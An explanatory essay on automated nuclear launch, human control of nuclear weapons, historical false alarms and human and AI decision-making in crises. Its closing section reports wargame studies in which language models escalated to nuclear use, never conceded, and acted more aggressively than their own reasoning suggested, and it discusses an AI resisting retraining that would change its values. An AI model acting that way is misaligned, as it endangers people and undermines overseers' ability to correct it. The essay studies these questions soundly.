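No country is known to have used an automatic launch system to threaten another, so Schwartz and Horowitz ran three experiments in Britain, registering their hypotheses in advance. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the scenario, Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the weapons. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO attack, and British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Russia has switched it on.

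In the first experiment, the researchers also wrote in the automated version that a computer would make the final decision. They removed that sentence from later experiments because a real system might have an override. Each member of the public read one version, while the members of parliament (MPs) read both in random order. The table shows the effect of automating the threat.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
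|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference, about 39% in both versions |
| Support for defying the threat | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

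In the first experiment, 20 percent of people strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9 percent for the ordinary one. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported defying Putin, depending on the version.

The public's answers fit the theory quite well, at least on whether Russia would carry out its threat, but the MPs' answers do not. According to the theory, automation makes people back down because it makes the threat more believable, yet the MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when they could not bargain with a computer, or may have thought that an automated threat would be easier to cite as an excuse to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment did not test them. The MPs' result is also fragile, because its p-value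 of about 0.02 would narrowly miss the stricter threshold of 0.017 that a statistician might apply when testing three outcomes.

Schwartz and Horowitz had expected automated threats to make the public more hostile to Russia, and more supportive of military spending, than ordinary nuclear threats did. They found no significant difference, perhaps because any nuclear threat had already made people about as hostile as they could get. An aggressor might therefore face little extra backlash for automating its threat.

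The experiments tested an aggressor's threat, which automation should strengthen more than it strengthens a threat to retaliate. A leader has less reason to start a nuclear war over Estonia than to answer a nuclear attack on his own cities, so w in the model above should be lower and a machine could raise it by more. But the MPs put the chance of a Russian launch at about 39 percent even when Putin kept control, so they did not regard the ordinary threat as empty. If the theory is right, automation helps a country that wants to keep conquered territory more than one that wants to prevent a nuclear attack on itself.

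### Making the adversary believe it

A doomsday machine cannot deter an adversary who doesn't know it exists. Perimeter had been in service for more than eight years when Blair described it in public. The Soviet proposal for a fully automatic version addressed this problem, since the leadership would have officially told the adversary when it switched the system on.

Announcing such a system may not be enough to convince an adversary, however. Schwartz and Horowitz point out in an August 2026 article that a government would be unlikely to share the system's code, because an enemy might find a weakness in it. If automation makes threats more effective, governments also have a reason to lie about having it. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that control over nuclear weapons is presumably the power leaders would be least willing to give a computer. An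 adversary could reason the same way and conclude that the system must have an off switch.

Schwartz and Horowitz reply that even a modest chance that the system is real may make an adversary more cautious. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for building the system, because a bluff could then provide much of the benefit without the danger. Their participants did not have to judge whether the system was real, since in the scenario intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was on.

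Secrecy makes more sense if a system like Perimeter is also meant to reassure its owners. Leaders confident that somebody will retaliate after their deaths have less reason to launch at the first warning. This is a good argument for backup communications and a protected command post, but it does not require removing the officers.

### Accidents and submarines

An automatic system makes nuclear war less likely only if the deliberate attacks it prevents outnumber the accidental ones it causes. Suppose the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 10,000 per year. Even a system that eliminated this danger would do more harm than good if its yearly chance of launching by mistake were higher than 1 in 10,000, and nobody could test it for long enough to rule out such an error rate.

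If both countries automate retaliation, each is also exposed to the other's mistakes. A false launch by one would cause the other's system to retaliate as designed, so the risk of an accidental war would roughly double, and neither country could back down. Hackers would also have two systems to attack, and a third country might want the first two to destroy each other.

The danger depends heavily on what triggers the launch. Perimeter's officers wait for nuclear explosions, so a false radar track could not by itself give them authority to fire. Lowther and McGiffin's system would respond to its own assessment that an attack was coming, which makes it vulnerable to false alarms. O'Brien adds that an enemy would feed it misleading data before a war and destroy its sensors once the war began. Lowther's 2025 version would respond to a loss of contact with the president, which a power failure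 or cyberattack could also cause.

Submarines weaken the case for taking such risks. A country that always has missile submarines hidden at sea can retaliate days after an attack, whatever has happened to its capital. Lowther could object that submarines protect the weapons but not the leader's ability to order their use. O'Brien's answer is the letter of last resort, a sealed instruction that a leader writes in advance and the submarine's commander opens if the government has been destroyed. Like Lowther's proposal, the letter lets a leader choose beforehand, but a person still has to judge whether the government is gone.

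AI might eventually make submarines easier to find. Shanahan warns that this could erode a country's confidence in its ability to retaliate. But automation would be a poor remedy, because a computer cannot launch missiles from submarines that have been sunk. Automation could help only by firing before the enemy's weapons arrived, when a false alarm would be most dangerous. Missiles on trucks or trains, which Lowther and McGiffin also discuss, would be a safer replacement.

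The argument for automation is stronger for a country with a few nuclear weapons, no submarines at sea and leaders who expect to die in the first minutes of a war. Even then, it could justify removing the last human decision only if the country's officers were so unlikely to obey an order to retaliate that an attacker would risk a strike.

### Removing human choice on purpose

Supporters of the performance view would exclude a person from the launch decision if that person was likely to make mistakes. Deterrence theory gives a reason to exclude even a person with perfect judgment, because that judgment may lead them not to launch. Podvig recalls that in the 1970s the central command post mistakenly told Soviet missile units to prepare for launch, and that most commanders suspected an error and did not follow the procedure. A humanist sees this as a safeguard that worked, but an American planner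 who learned of it might have concluded that Soviet officers would also hesitate in a real war.

A hospital loses little by letting AI advise and leaving the choice to the patient. A similar compromise is difficult for automatic retaliation, because a human veto would bring back the doubt about whether the country would retaliate, which the system was meant to remove. A government could keep the veto secret, but then it would have to deceive its own citizens about who controls the weapons, and its adversary might respond to the bluff by building a real automatic system.

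Defenders of automation could say that the human choice comes earlier, when a leader switches the system on, and that binding oneself can be an exercise of agency. Ulysses, for example, had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. But he bound only himself, and the sailors untied him once the ship had passed. A leader who activates an automatic system binds millions of people at home and abroad, most of whom never agreed to it, and nobody can stop the system if it starts to launch by mistake.

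Leaving the decision to a human probably weakens deterrence very little, because weapons that can survive a first strike and a backup chain of human command already make retaliation likely enough to deter almost any attacker. People who reject nuclear deterrence altogether would object to the threat whether a human or a machine carried it out. But even someone who accepts the threat can want a person to be able to call off retaliation once deterrence has failed, since retaliating would then kill millions and probably save very few.

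Schwartz and Horowitz oppose automatic launch despite their findings. They recommend that nuclear states strengthen their ability to retaliate after an attack, threaten sanctions against any country that automates launch, and agree to a binding ban that each also writes into domestic law. They concede that such a ban might be impossible to verify. It could still have some effect, because a government that had promised to keep people in control could not threaten automatic launch without admitting it had broken that promise.

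## Objections to human control as the right standard

Many people who believe a machine should never launch a nuclear weapon also oppose launches ordered by people. They distrust the demand to keep a person in control because it implies that a launch would be acceptable if a person ordered it. Other critics ask why humans should come first if other beings, perhaps including some future AI systems, also have interests that matter.

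### Making the weapon look responsible

*Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says that efforts to govern AI in nuclear weapons have centred on keeping a human in the loop. People who want to abolish the weapons think this focus helps the governments that own them. If the public argues about whether a president or a computer should order a launch, a government that chooses the president seems to have acted responsibly, even though its missiles would kill the same people either way.

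*Beyond Anthropic's Red Line* (2026), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, expresses a similar suspicion about military AI in general and distinguishes human control from human judgment. A weapon that fires only on a human command is under human control in this sense, but judgment requires someone to work out from the circumstances whether the target is lawful. An officer who approves a strike without working this out makes the strike look more legitimate than it is. Opponents of nuclear weapons go further and think no amount of judgment could make it right to destroy a city.

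Melissa Parke (2023), who heads the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, argues that regulating the new risks from technology "will never be enough". She wants governments to stop spending on their nuclear arsenals, even when the stated purpose is to protect them from cyberattack. In paragraph 194 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, Pope Leo XIV writes that fear of destroying humanity once led governments to negotiate, but that they have abandoned negotiation and are developing smaller weapons that seem easier to use. He blames this partly on the "erroneous belief that nuclear deterrence is an indispensable prerequisite for security". He also warns that the treaty banning nuclear weapons may remain largely symbolic because the major nuclear powers have not joined it.

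Some evidence suggests that promises about AI help these powers look responsible while they resist disarmament. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges them to pursue disarmament talks, met in 2026 to review it. In their reports to the conference, the United States and Russia both declared that people would keep control of nuclear weapons, a promise that required little of them. Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, said in a speech, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, that the five nuclear powers the treaty recognises then forced the removal of every passage committing them to begin disarmament negotiations. But nuclear powers were resisting disarmament long before AI became an issue, so the promise can't be the main reason they resist it now.

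One way to avoid giving them cover is to demand both things at once. The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration, does this. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that more than 200 people attended the assembly near Rome in July 2026, including Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders and AI specialists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their declaration says that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch nuclear weapons, and calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It also calls for negotiations, on an agreed timetable, to eliminate nuclear weapons. Until then, it calls on countries to lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide and move away from launch-on-warning.

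The word "reckless" leaves room for some AI in these systems, and the declaration does not specify how much. IPPNW, an international physicians' group and a partner in the event, went there to argue for abolishing nuclear weapons and for a permanent firewall between them and AI. A government that wants to keep its nuclear weapons could also quote the sentence about automated launch and ignore the rest of the declaration.

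### One leader with sole authority

"Human control" may mean control by a single human. The United States promised in its 2026 report to the NPT conference, quoted by the Arms Control Association, to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". A defence law that Congress passed for 2025 likewise refers to human actions "in execution of decisions by the President". These texts require people to inform the president and carry out the president's orders, but they do not require anyone to agree with the president.

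Suppose a president, furious at an insult, orders a nuclear strike on a country that has attacked nobody. Every adviser objects. An officer might refuse the order as unlawful, but no official has the authority to veto it, and if the officers obey, the government will have fully kept its promise of human control. Kimball warns of this danger when he says that countries are already vulnerable to "potentially irrational behavior" from the handful of people with sole authority, even before AI adds errors.

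Requiring other officials to consent would not satisfy an abolitionist, who would say that several people have no more right than one person to kill a city's inhabitants.

### The reply from deterrence

Defenders of deterrence answer that somebody has to hold this power because the threat prevents wars. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a full-scale war against each other, and a country that disarmed alone would be vulnerable to rivals that did not. On this view, it is right both to have the weapons and to guard them carefully. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) works within the existing system in this way. It weighs the benefits of AI for tasks such as maintenance and planning against the risks, and includes meaningful human control among its five principles.

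Critics doubt that the long peace proves much. Leo argues that deterrence has become more fragile because the world now has more than two opposing sides. Kimball adds that governments keep looking for more usable weapons and rehearsing limited nuclear wars to make their threats believable. He calls deterrence "a scheme for making war less probable by making nuclear war more probable".

Both sides could be right about the direction of these effects and still disagree about their size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deterrence lowers the yearly chance of a conventional war that would kill 10 million people from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500. That saves 80,000 lives per year on average. If deterrence also creates a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a nuclear war that would kill 500 million, it causes 500,000 deaths per year on average, far more than it prevents. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, it causes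 50,000, fewer than it prevents. The two effects balance at about 1 in 6,000, and nobody can estimate the real risk precisely enough to say whether it is above or below that.

Defenders of deterrence can also argue that a limit on AI could be achieved sooner than abolition, because no country would have to give up a weapon. Recent diplomacy partly supports them. All five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, along with India and Pakistan, have endorsed human control in some form, and the UN General Assembly has urged states to adopt it in their policies. Meanwhile, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in early 2026, and the NPT review ended without agreement for the third time in a row.

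But a limit that is easy to promise may be hard to verify. Kimball proposes that the five powers freeze their long-range launchers at current numbers: fewer than 800 each for the United States and Russia, about 550 for China, and about 96 for Britain and France together. Other countries could largely check such a freeze by satellite. A ban on AI in launch systems would be much harder to check, because governments would be reluctant to show inspectors the software. The governments have not even settled what they are promising. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) finds little clarity about national positions or the meaning of "human control". The argument about timing is right about pledges, but a launcher freeze might be easier to turn into a treaty that countries could trust.

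### If nobody should have the power

Even if the abolitionists' objection is right, automated launch is no more acceptable. Someone can oppose all death sentences, including those judges impose, and still insist that no computer may impose one. Similarly, the rule "no launch without a human decision" makes a human decision necessary but not sufficient. Parke herself campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons and also wants to keep AI out of them.

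Humanists would have to give up the idea that citizens can, through their leaders, rightfully choose to use nuclear weapons. People would keep the power to refuse a launch and to dismantle the arsenal, but no one would have a right to order a launch. An AI tool that helps a president choose targets faster would be objectionable even with the president fully in control, because it makes a launch easier. A longer delay before any launch would be an improvement, as would a rule that requires several people to consent to a launch and lets any one of them stop it. Such a rule might weaken the threat to retaliate, as defenders of deterrence would object.

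Parke goes too far in dismissing protection against cyberattack as futile. Even a successful disarmament treaty would take years to carry out, and hackers could cause a launch in the meantime. The Rome Declaration more sensibly asks nuclear states to review their systems for vulnerability to cyberattack. Parke has reason to be suspicious of spending on "safety", however, because a government can cite safety to justify buying a new generation of missiles.

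### Priority for humans as a bias

The philosopher Peter Singer made the argument about species famous in his 1975 book *Animal Liberation*. Pain is bad for whoever feels it, and belonging to another species doesn't make it hurt less. Singer concludes that equal interests deserve equal consideration, and that discounting an animal's suffering because the animal is not human is a prejudice, which he calls speciesism and compares to racism. He does not think that every being should have the same rights, since a pig, for example, has an interest in not suffering but none in voting.

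If moral consideration depends on the ability to feel or want things, being made of silicon is no better a reason to ignore a being's interests than belonging to another species. An AI system with experiences could suffer from the way people treat it, and a framework that always puts human aims first might allow people to harm it badly for a trivial benefit. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a system has experiences. Its own statements are weak evidence because it learned to talk about feelings from human writing.

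This worry is behind some of the hostility to Suleyman's plan for powerful AI that remains subordinate to people. Some readers of his essay feared that it would lead companies to dismiss every ethical concern about digital minds and treat those minds the way farms treat animals. One reader thought Suleyman was asking for slaves, and that having slaves would be bad for people too, even if the systems never rebelled. Suleyman has said that evidence of consciousness could change his mind about rights for AI, but a company that sells subordinate AI would have a strong financial reason not to find that evidence.

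Calling these systems slaves may seem odd if they want only to be useful, because a slave works against her will. Critics reply that developers gave the systems this desire.

### Controlling the values of those who come after us

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith approaches this problem through C. S. Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis imagined a generation that learns to give its descendants whatever values it likes. He called the few people in charge "conditioners" and thought they would be tyrants over everyone born later. Parents who believe in an objective morality teach their children a standard that they must follow themselves, as an old bird teaches a young one to fly. The conditioners accept no such standard and shape people as a poultry-keeper raises chickens, for purposes the chickens know nothing about.

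Carlsmith thinks people who build advanced AI could be in a similar position. Even if everyone alive voted on the values that would guide the future, the voters would be few compared with those who had to live with the result. But he rejects Lewis's view that such influence is always tyranny. Suppose somebody can create either Alice, who only wants to make paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy. Creating Bob does not enslave him, because he acts on his own values and is glad to exist. Creating Alice and then altering her brain while she slept, until she thought like Bob, would be very different.

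AI training may resemble the break-in. Developers adjust a system's network repeatedly, and Carlsmith points out that the system might acquire values during this process that it would prefer to keep. Further training would then be something like brainwashing. He thinks this can sometimes be justified, for example if shooting a Nazi with a dart that made him permanently kind were the only way to stop him from killing five children. Carlsmith would judge the same dart very differently if the target were a law-abiding neighbour stacking paperclips in her back garden.

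Humanists tend to ask both that AI systems be denied certain decisions and that they always serve people, but Carlsmith's distinction separates these demands. Engineers can deny an AI system launch authority by leaving it unconnected to the launch system, which protects people's lives without altering what the AI wants. A capable system that badly wanted to launch might find a way around this, so developers would also have to train it to respect some limits, which would be permissible by the reasoning in the dart example. Training it to want nothing except to serve people goes far beyond self-defence. If AI systems turn out to have interests, Carlsmith's worry might count against the promise of AI that always serves people, but not against the rule about launch authority.

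The same is true of the worry about later human generations. A future parliament can repeal a rule that a person must authorise every launch, but people under an automatic system that nobody could safely switch off would have to live with its designers' values.

### Dignity, personhood and the right to rule

Tasioulas denies that valuing human beings requires devaluing other beings. He discusses Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose narrator, an artificial companion, speculates that people are special because others love them. Tasioulas finds this circular, since it is unclear how love could give someone value unless those who love already had value. He also asks whether unloved people would then have no dignity. He leaves open whether a non-religious account of human worth can succeed, but says that if one does, other beings could still have a distinct kind of dignity.

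Singer would ask whether that other kind counts for less. Tasioulas thinks it does, at least for the beings we know, largely because of human reason. This view is risky for a humanist, because a machine that reasoned better than people might then rank above them. In 2022 Tasioulas considered the dignity of intelligent machines too speculative to be a priority, but the issue is harder to set aside now.

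Leo XIV (2026) denies that AI systems have any such standing. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address to AI scientists and other experts on 30 October, he said that machines are tools, not persons, and that they have no body and feel neither joy nor pain. He also objected on practical grounds to granting them rights or legal personhood, saying that this "risks obscuring human responsibility" and would leave victims to confront "a faceless entity" (English version quoted in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*).

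The practical reason has force even for someone who thinks machines might feel pain. If the law held an AI system responsible for an accident, its owner could put it in a separate legal entity with almost no money, leaving an injured person with nobody worth suing. But this argument only concerns liability. A law could still protect AI systems from suffering while making their owners pay for any damage, just as many countries forbid cruelty to dogs without making dogs legally responsible for bites.

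In the same address, Leo said that effective, informed and responsible human control must extend to decisions about life, freedom and the use of force. This goes beyond the lethal or irreversible decisions in his encyclical. For example, it would cover adding a traveller to a border-control database, which officials can reverse if it is a mistake. He also urged governments meeting in Geneva that November to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons.

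Having interests does not give anyone a right to rule, but humanists should be careful with this distinction, because opponents of votes for women used to say that husbands would look after their wives' interests. If an AI system had interests and understood politics well, it might have a reasonable claim to some voice in decisions that affected it, though that would be far short of decisive control. A Frenchwoman has the same dignity as an American but no authority over American missiles, and almost no Americans have that authority either. Denying AI systems launch authority therefore treats them no worse in this respect than almost everyone else.

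If the objection about bias succeeds, humanists can no longer exclude a machine just for being a machine. They would have to argue instead that whoever makes the decision must be answerable for it and removable by citizens. Today's AI systems do not meet the first condition, because no court or electorate could hold them to account in any way that mattered to the survivors. Developers can also change their systems' goals, so a country that gave an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons might in effect be giving it to a company. A future system might overcome these problems and qualify for the same authority as a president, but nuclear abolitionists would object to its authority for the same reason they object to the president's.

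## Would people or AI systems make better nuclear decisions?

No country with nuclear weapons has suffered a nuclear attack, so nobody knows how well its leaders would decide whether to retaliate. The closest evidence comes from false alarms, when officers had a few minutes to judge whether missiles were really coming.

### How people handled false alarms

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario simulating a Soviet attack got into the live warning display at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for attacks on North America. The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles in flight. Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the response in a memo to President Carter, forwarded with the covering note *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). Within about a minute, officers saw that the satellites and radars were working normally but had detected none of these missiles. They concluded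 in less than six minutes that the alarm was false, and no nuclear-armed aircraft took off.

Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was in a worse position to judge what was happening. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former member of the White House staff. In Gates's account, Odom woke Brzezinski to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was one minute from calling the president when Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates was repeating Brzezinski's story, so the details may be wrong, but it is believable that Brzezinski, in bed with a telephone, could not check the warning against the radar as an officer at a screen could.

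Brown wrote to Carter again seven months later. In the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), he explained that a faulty minicomputer had been putting random 2s into messages that should have contained only zeroes. On 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. A display at the Pentagon showed 220 missiles as having already landed. Engineers added a software check, but it missed the same fault three days later, and the crews started their engines again. Both times, officers called off the alert because no sensor had reported a launch.

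Brown concluded from the 1979 alarm that the system rightly let human judgment override computer mistakes. This is partly true, since people recognised errors that no engineer had planned for. But they did so with a simple comparison, and a program could also be written to distrust a display that shows missiles the sensors have not detected. These alarms support having several independent sources of information at least as strongly as they support having people. Brown also attributed the 1979 alarm partly to improper test procedures, which were a human failure.

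The best case for human judgment is the alarm of 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet bunker that received data from new early-warning satellites when the computer reported five American launches. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001) suggest in *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* that high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight into the sensors of a satellite that happened to be in line with the base and the sun.

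Petrov reported a malfunction, although his instructions were to rely on the computer. He reasoned that nobody starts a nuclear war with only five missiles. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he added that other operators had seen nothing, and that the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks so cleanly that he became suspicious. Thirty years later, he said he had thought the alert was about as likely to be real as false.

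Petrov probably did not prevent a nuclear war, although popular accounts say he did. Pavel Podvig explains on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the computer sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically and that at least three more command centres would have assessed it. The Soviet Union also planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching. At most, the General Staff would have issued a preliminary command that made retaliation possible. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a hostile Russian account, cites a retired general who says the satellites were still on trial and not yet part of the system for controlling the missiles. It also points out that Petrov's story changed between interviews.

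Even so, Petrov's judgment was good. Podvig notes that the satellites' designers were proud that a computer made the assessment, and Petrov contradicted the computer for a reason that was not in its program. But Petrov thought that his colleagues, who were professional soldiers trained to obey orders, would have passed the alarm on. If he was right, the episode is more evidence about Petrov than about people in general. Today's language models could also produce the argument about five missiles, partly because they have learned from many texts about him. And the argument is not always sound, because an attacker might fire a few missiles first to kill the enemy's leaders.

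### Why a record of survival is weak evidence

None of these incidents led to nuclear war. If one had, there might be no archive and few historians to study it, so the worst human failures could never have entered the record. Relying on that record can therefore make human nuclear decisions look safer than they are.

The record would be weak evidence even without this bias, because it is short. Besides the alarms above, the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes one in October 1979, when a warning system reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Odom thought he had four or five minutes left and wondered how to use them. That makes five serious alarms, counting both of those in June 1980. If each had a 10 percent chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance of getting through all five would still be 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so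 the record is quite compatible with a failure rate that nobody would accept.

The circumstances may also have helped. In criticism summarised by the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officers might have reacted more dangerously if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. When journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see the American alert and respond with one of their own, a US defense official could not promise that they wouldn't.

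None of this is evidence in favour of AI, which has no comparable record. The details of the incidents are still more informative than the outcome, because they show which safeguards worked: independent sensors, officers who knew how those sensors behaved, and enough time to check.

### Why most alarms are false

Petrov's estimate of even odds was probably much too high. A real attack is so rare that even an excellent warning system will produce mostly false alarms. Let *p* be the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* the chance that the system detects it, and *f* the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack. The chance that an alarm is real is

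$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose the daily chance of an attack is 1 in 100,000, the system detects 99 percent of attacks, and it gives one false alarm per 1,000 days. Over 100,000 days, or about 274 years, it would detect, on average, 0.99 real attacks and give 100 false alarms. About 1 percent of its alarms would therefore be real.

| Daily chance of attack | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
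|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | One per 1,000 days | 1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | One per 100,000 days | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | One per 10 million days | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | One per 100,000 days | 9% |
| 1 in 100, during a crisis | One per 1,000 days | 91% |

The second row shows what would happen if AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer. If a country launched at every alarm, about half of its launches would still start a nuclear war by mistake. Detecting more real attacks would help even less. If the system in the first row detected every attack, the chance that an alarm was real would stay at about 1 percent.

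A second sensor that fails for different reasons helps much more. Suppose a radar system also detects 99 percent of attacks, and gives a false warning in only 1 in 1,000 of the cases where the satellites do. If both report an attack under the conditions in the first row, the chance that it is real rises from 1 percent to about 91 percent. If the radar shows nothing, the chance falls to about 1 in 10,000. The officers in 1979 and 1980 had warnings that other sensors did not confirm, so they had good reason to stand down quickly, whether or not they calculated the odds.

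This benefit disappears if one cause can make both systems fail. Sunlight on clouds would not cause a false radar warning, but a hacker might cause false warnings from both systems, and so might a single AI program that combined their data before anyone saw it.

Computers can do this calculation perfectly, and people are often bad at it. But the result depends on *p*, which no sensor measures. Nobody has a record of nuclear attacks to estimate it from, and it changes with politics. The last row of the table uses the same warning system as the first, but an alarm in that row is probably real. In 1983, Soviet leaders feared a NATO exercise planned for that autumn was a cover for an invasion. Leaders who believed the daily chance of attack was 1 in 100 would have been 91 percent confident in an alarm caused by clouds.

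So the decision depends heavily on political judgment about what the adversary intends. People may be better at this than AI, or their fear may make them worse. The false alarms cannot show which is true because none of them reached a president.

### Experiments on people

Sharon Weiner, a political scientist, and Moritz Kütt, a researcher on nuclear weapons, used virtual reality to put people in the president's position. In *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a project at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, participants receive warning of an attack and have about 15 minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the attack destroys them. In late 2021, Weiner and Kütt ran one experiment and two observational studies with Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington.

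Participants could choose one of three nuclear responses or decline to respond. Kütt said in an interview republished in ISPR's *15 minutes to save the world* that most people picked an escalatory option and "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner said people wished they knew more but felt pressure to decide anyway. In a summary for a seminar at Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers concluded that their results cast doubt on whether a US president would decide rationally when facing an incoming strike.

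The simulation cannot show which participants chose well, because it ends when a military aide displays the launch codes and nobody learns what would have happened next. The participants were also students rather than presidents, though presidents get very little practice too. For *Nuclear Biscuit*, Weiner and Kütt (2025) deposited transcripts of what participants did and of the interviews afterwards. Other researchers could use these to check how strongly uncertainty about the warning affected participants' choices.

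Survey experiments have involved many more people, though the question they face is easier. In 2017, Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which a nuclear strike would save 20,000 American troops. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, about 56 percent approved of a strike that would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and approval fell only slightly, to about 48 percent, if it would kill two million. About 59 percent would have supported a president who ordered the strike, whichever death toll they read.

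The psychologist Paul Slovic and several colleagues then offered three choices instead of two: no strike, a weapon that kills 100,000 people, and one that kills two million. Some people who would have refused to strike when they had only two options chose the smaller weapon because it looked good beside the larger one. Shops use the same effect to sell popcorn by adding a medium size that makes the large look like a bargain.

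Weiner tested the opposite change in another survey experiment, and more people declined to launch when the list of options said that they could. Some of those who had picked the option with the fewest casualties evidently didn't want to launch at all, but hadn't thought of rejecting the list. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic, Rodriguez Nuesch and Vicente therefore recommend printing "do not launch" and "pause and verify" on the same page as the strike options, in the same format. This would be cheap and would help any president who was uneasy about launching.

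These results weaken the case for trusting human judgment under pressure, because the order to launch could depend on how an officer laid out a card. They also show that people vary greatly. In the surveys, Republicans and supporters of the death penalty were more willing to approve a strike, and women were more willing than men. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there is no general human approach to nuclear weapons, because so much depends on the context and the individual. If that is right, whether a person would decide better than an AI system would depend on who was president.

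But approving an imaginary strike on a questionnaire is easy. A president would know the deaths would be real and would probably hear objections from advisers. The Iranian scenario is also about using nuclear weapons first, to win a war, and people might respond quite differently to an alarm about an incoming attack.

### AI systems in simulated crises

Researchers have tested AI in a similar way, by giving language models imaginary crises. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had models play wargames between invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and a few games ended in nuclear use. Most of this research does not compare models with people, but Lamparth and colleagues gave the same US–China crisis, without nuclear options, to language models and national security experts. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the researchers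 changed the scenario. These studies are now mostly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models several times.

Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, ran longer games with better models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). He had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced its own intended move and then chose its actual one. Its options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

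| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic strikes | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of its games | 64% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7%, by choice |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14%, by accident |

Both sides made nuclear threats or preparations in 95 percent of the games. Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. Their mildest move was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of their moves. After one side made a nuclear move, the other de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

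GPT-5.2's behaviour depended on whether there was a deadline. In open-ended games it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost to both rivals. In games with a deadline it used them every time and won most of them. Payne warns that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, which could explain part of the change. The result still matters for nuclear decisions, because a president who must fire before enemy missiles land has a deadline. Developers who tested such a model only in crises without deadlines would think it much more peaceful than it is.

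The models' explanations were often perceptive, but their decisions were worse than those explanations suggested. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of further escalation, then threatened a strategic nuclear strike on the same turn. Gemini recognised that GPT-5.2's repeated bluffs might conceal a real attack, but predicted restraint anyway and lost.

In August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, by Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, reported much less nuclear use. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and how they framed the danger, and asked eight models every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose to do nothing, to threaten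 or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear force.

The share of escalation answers in which a model chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 percent for the Chinese model GLM. Nearly all of these were threats. No model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.
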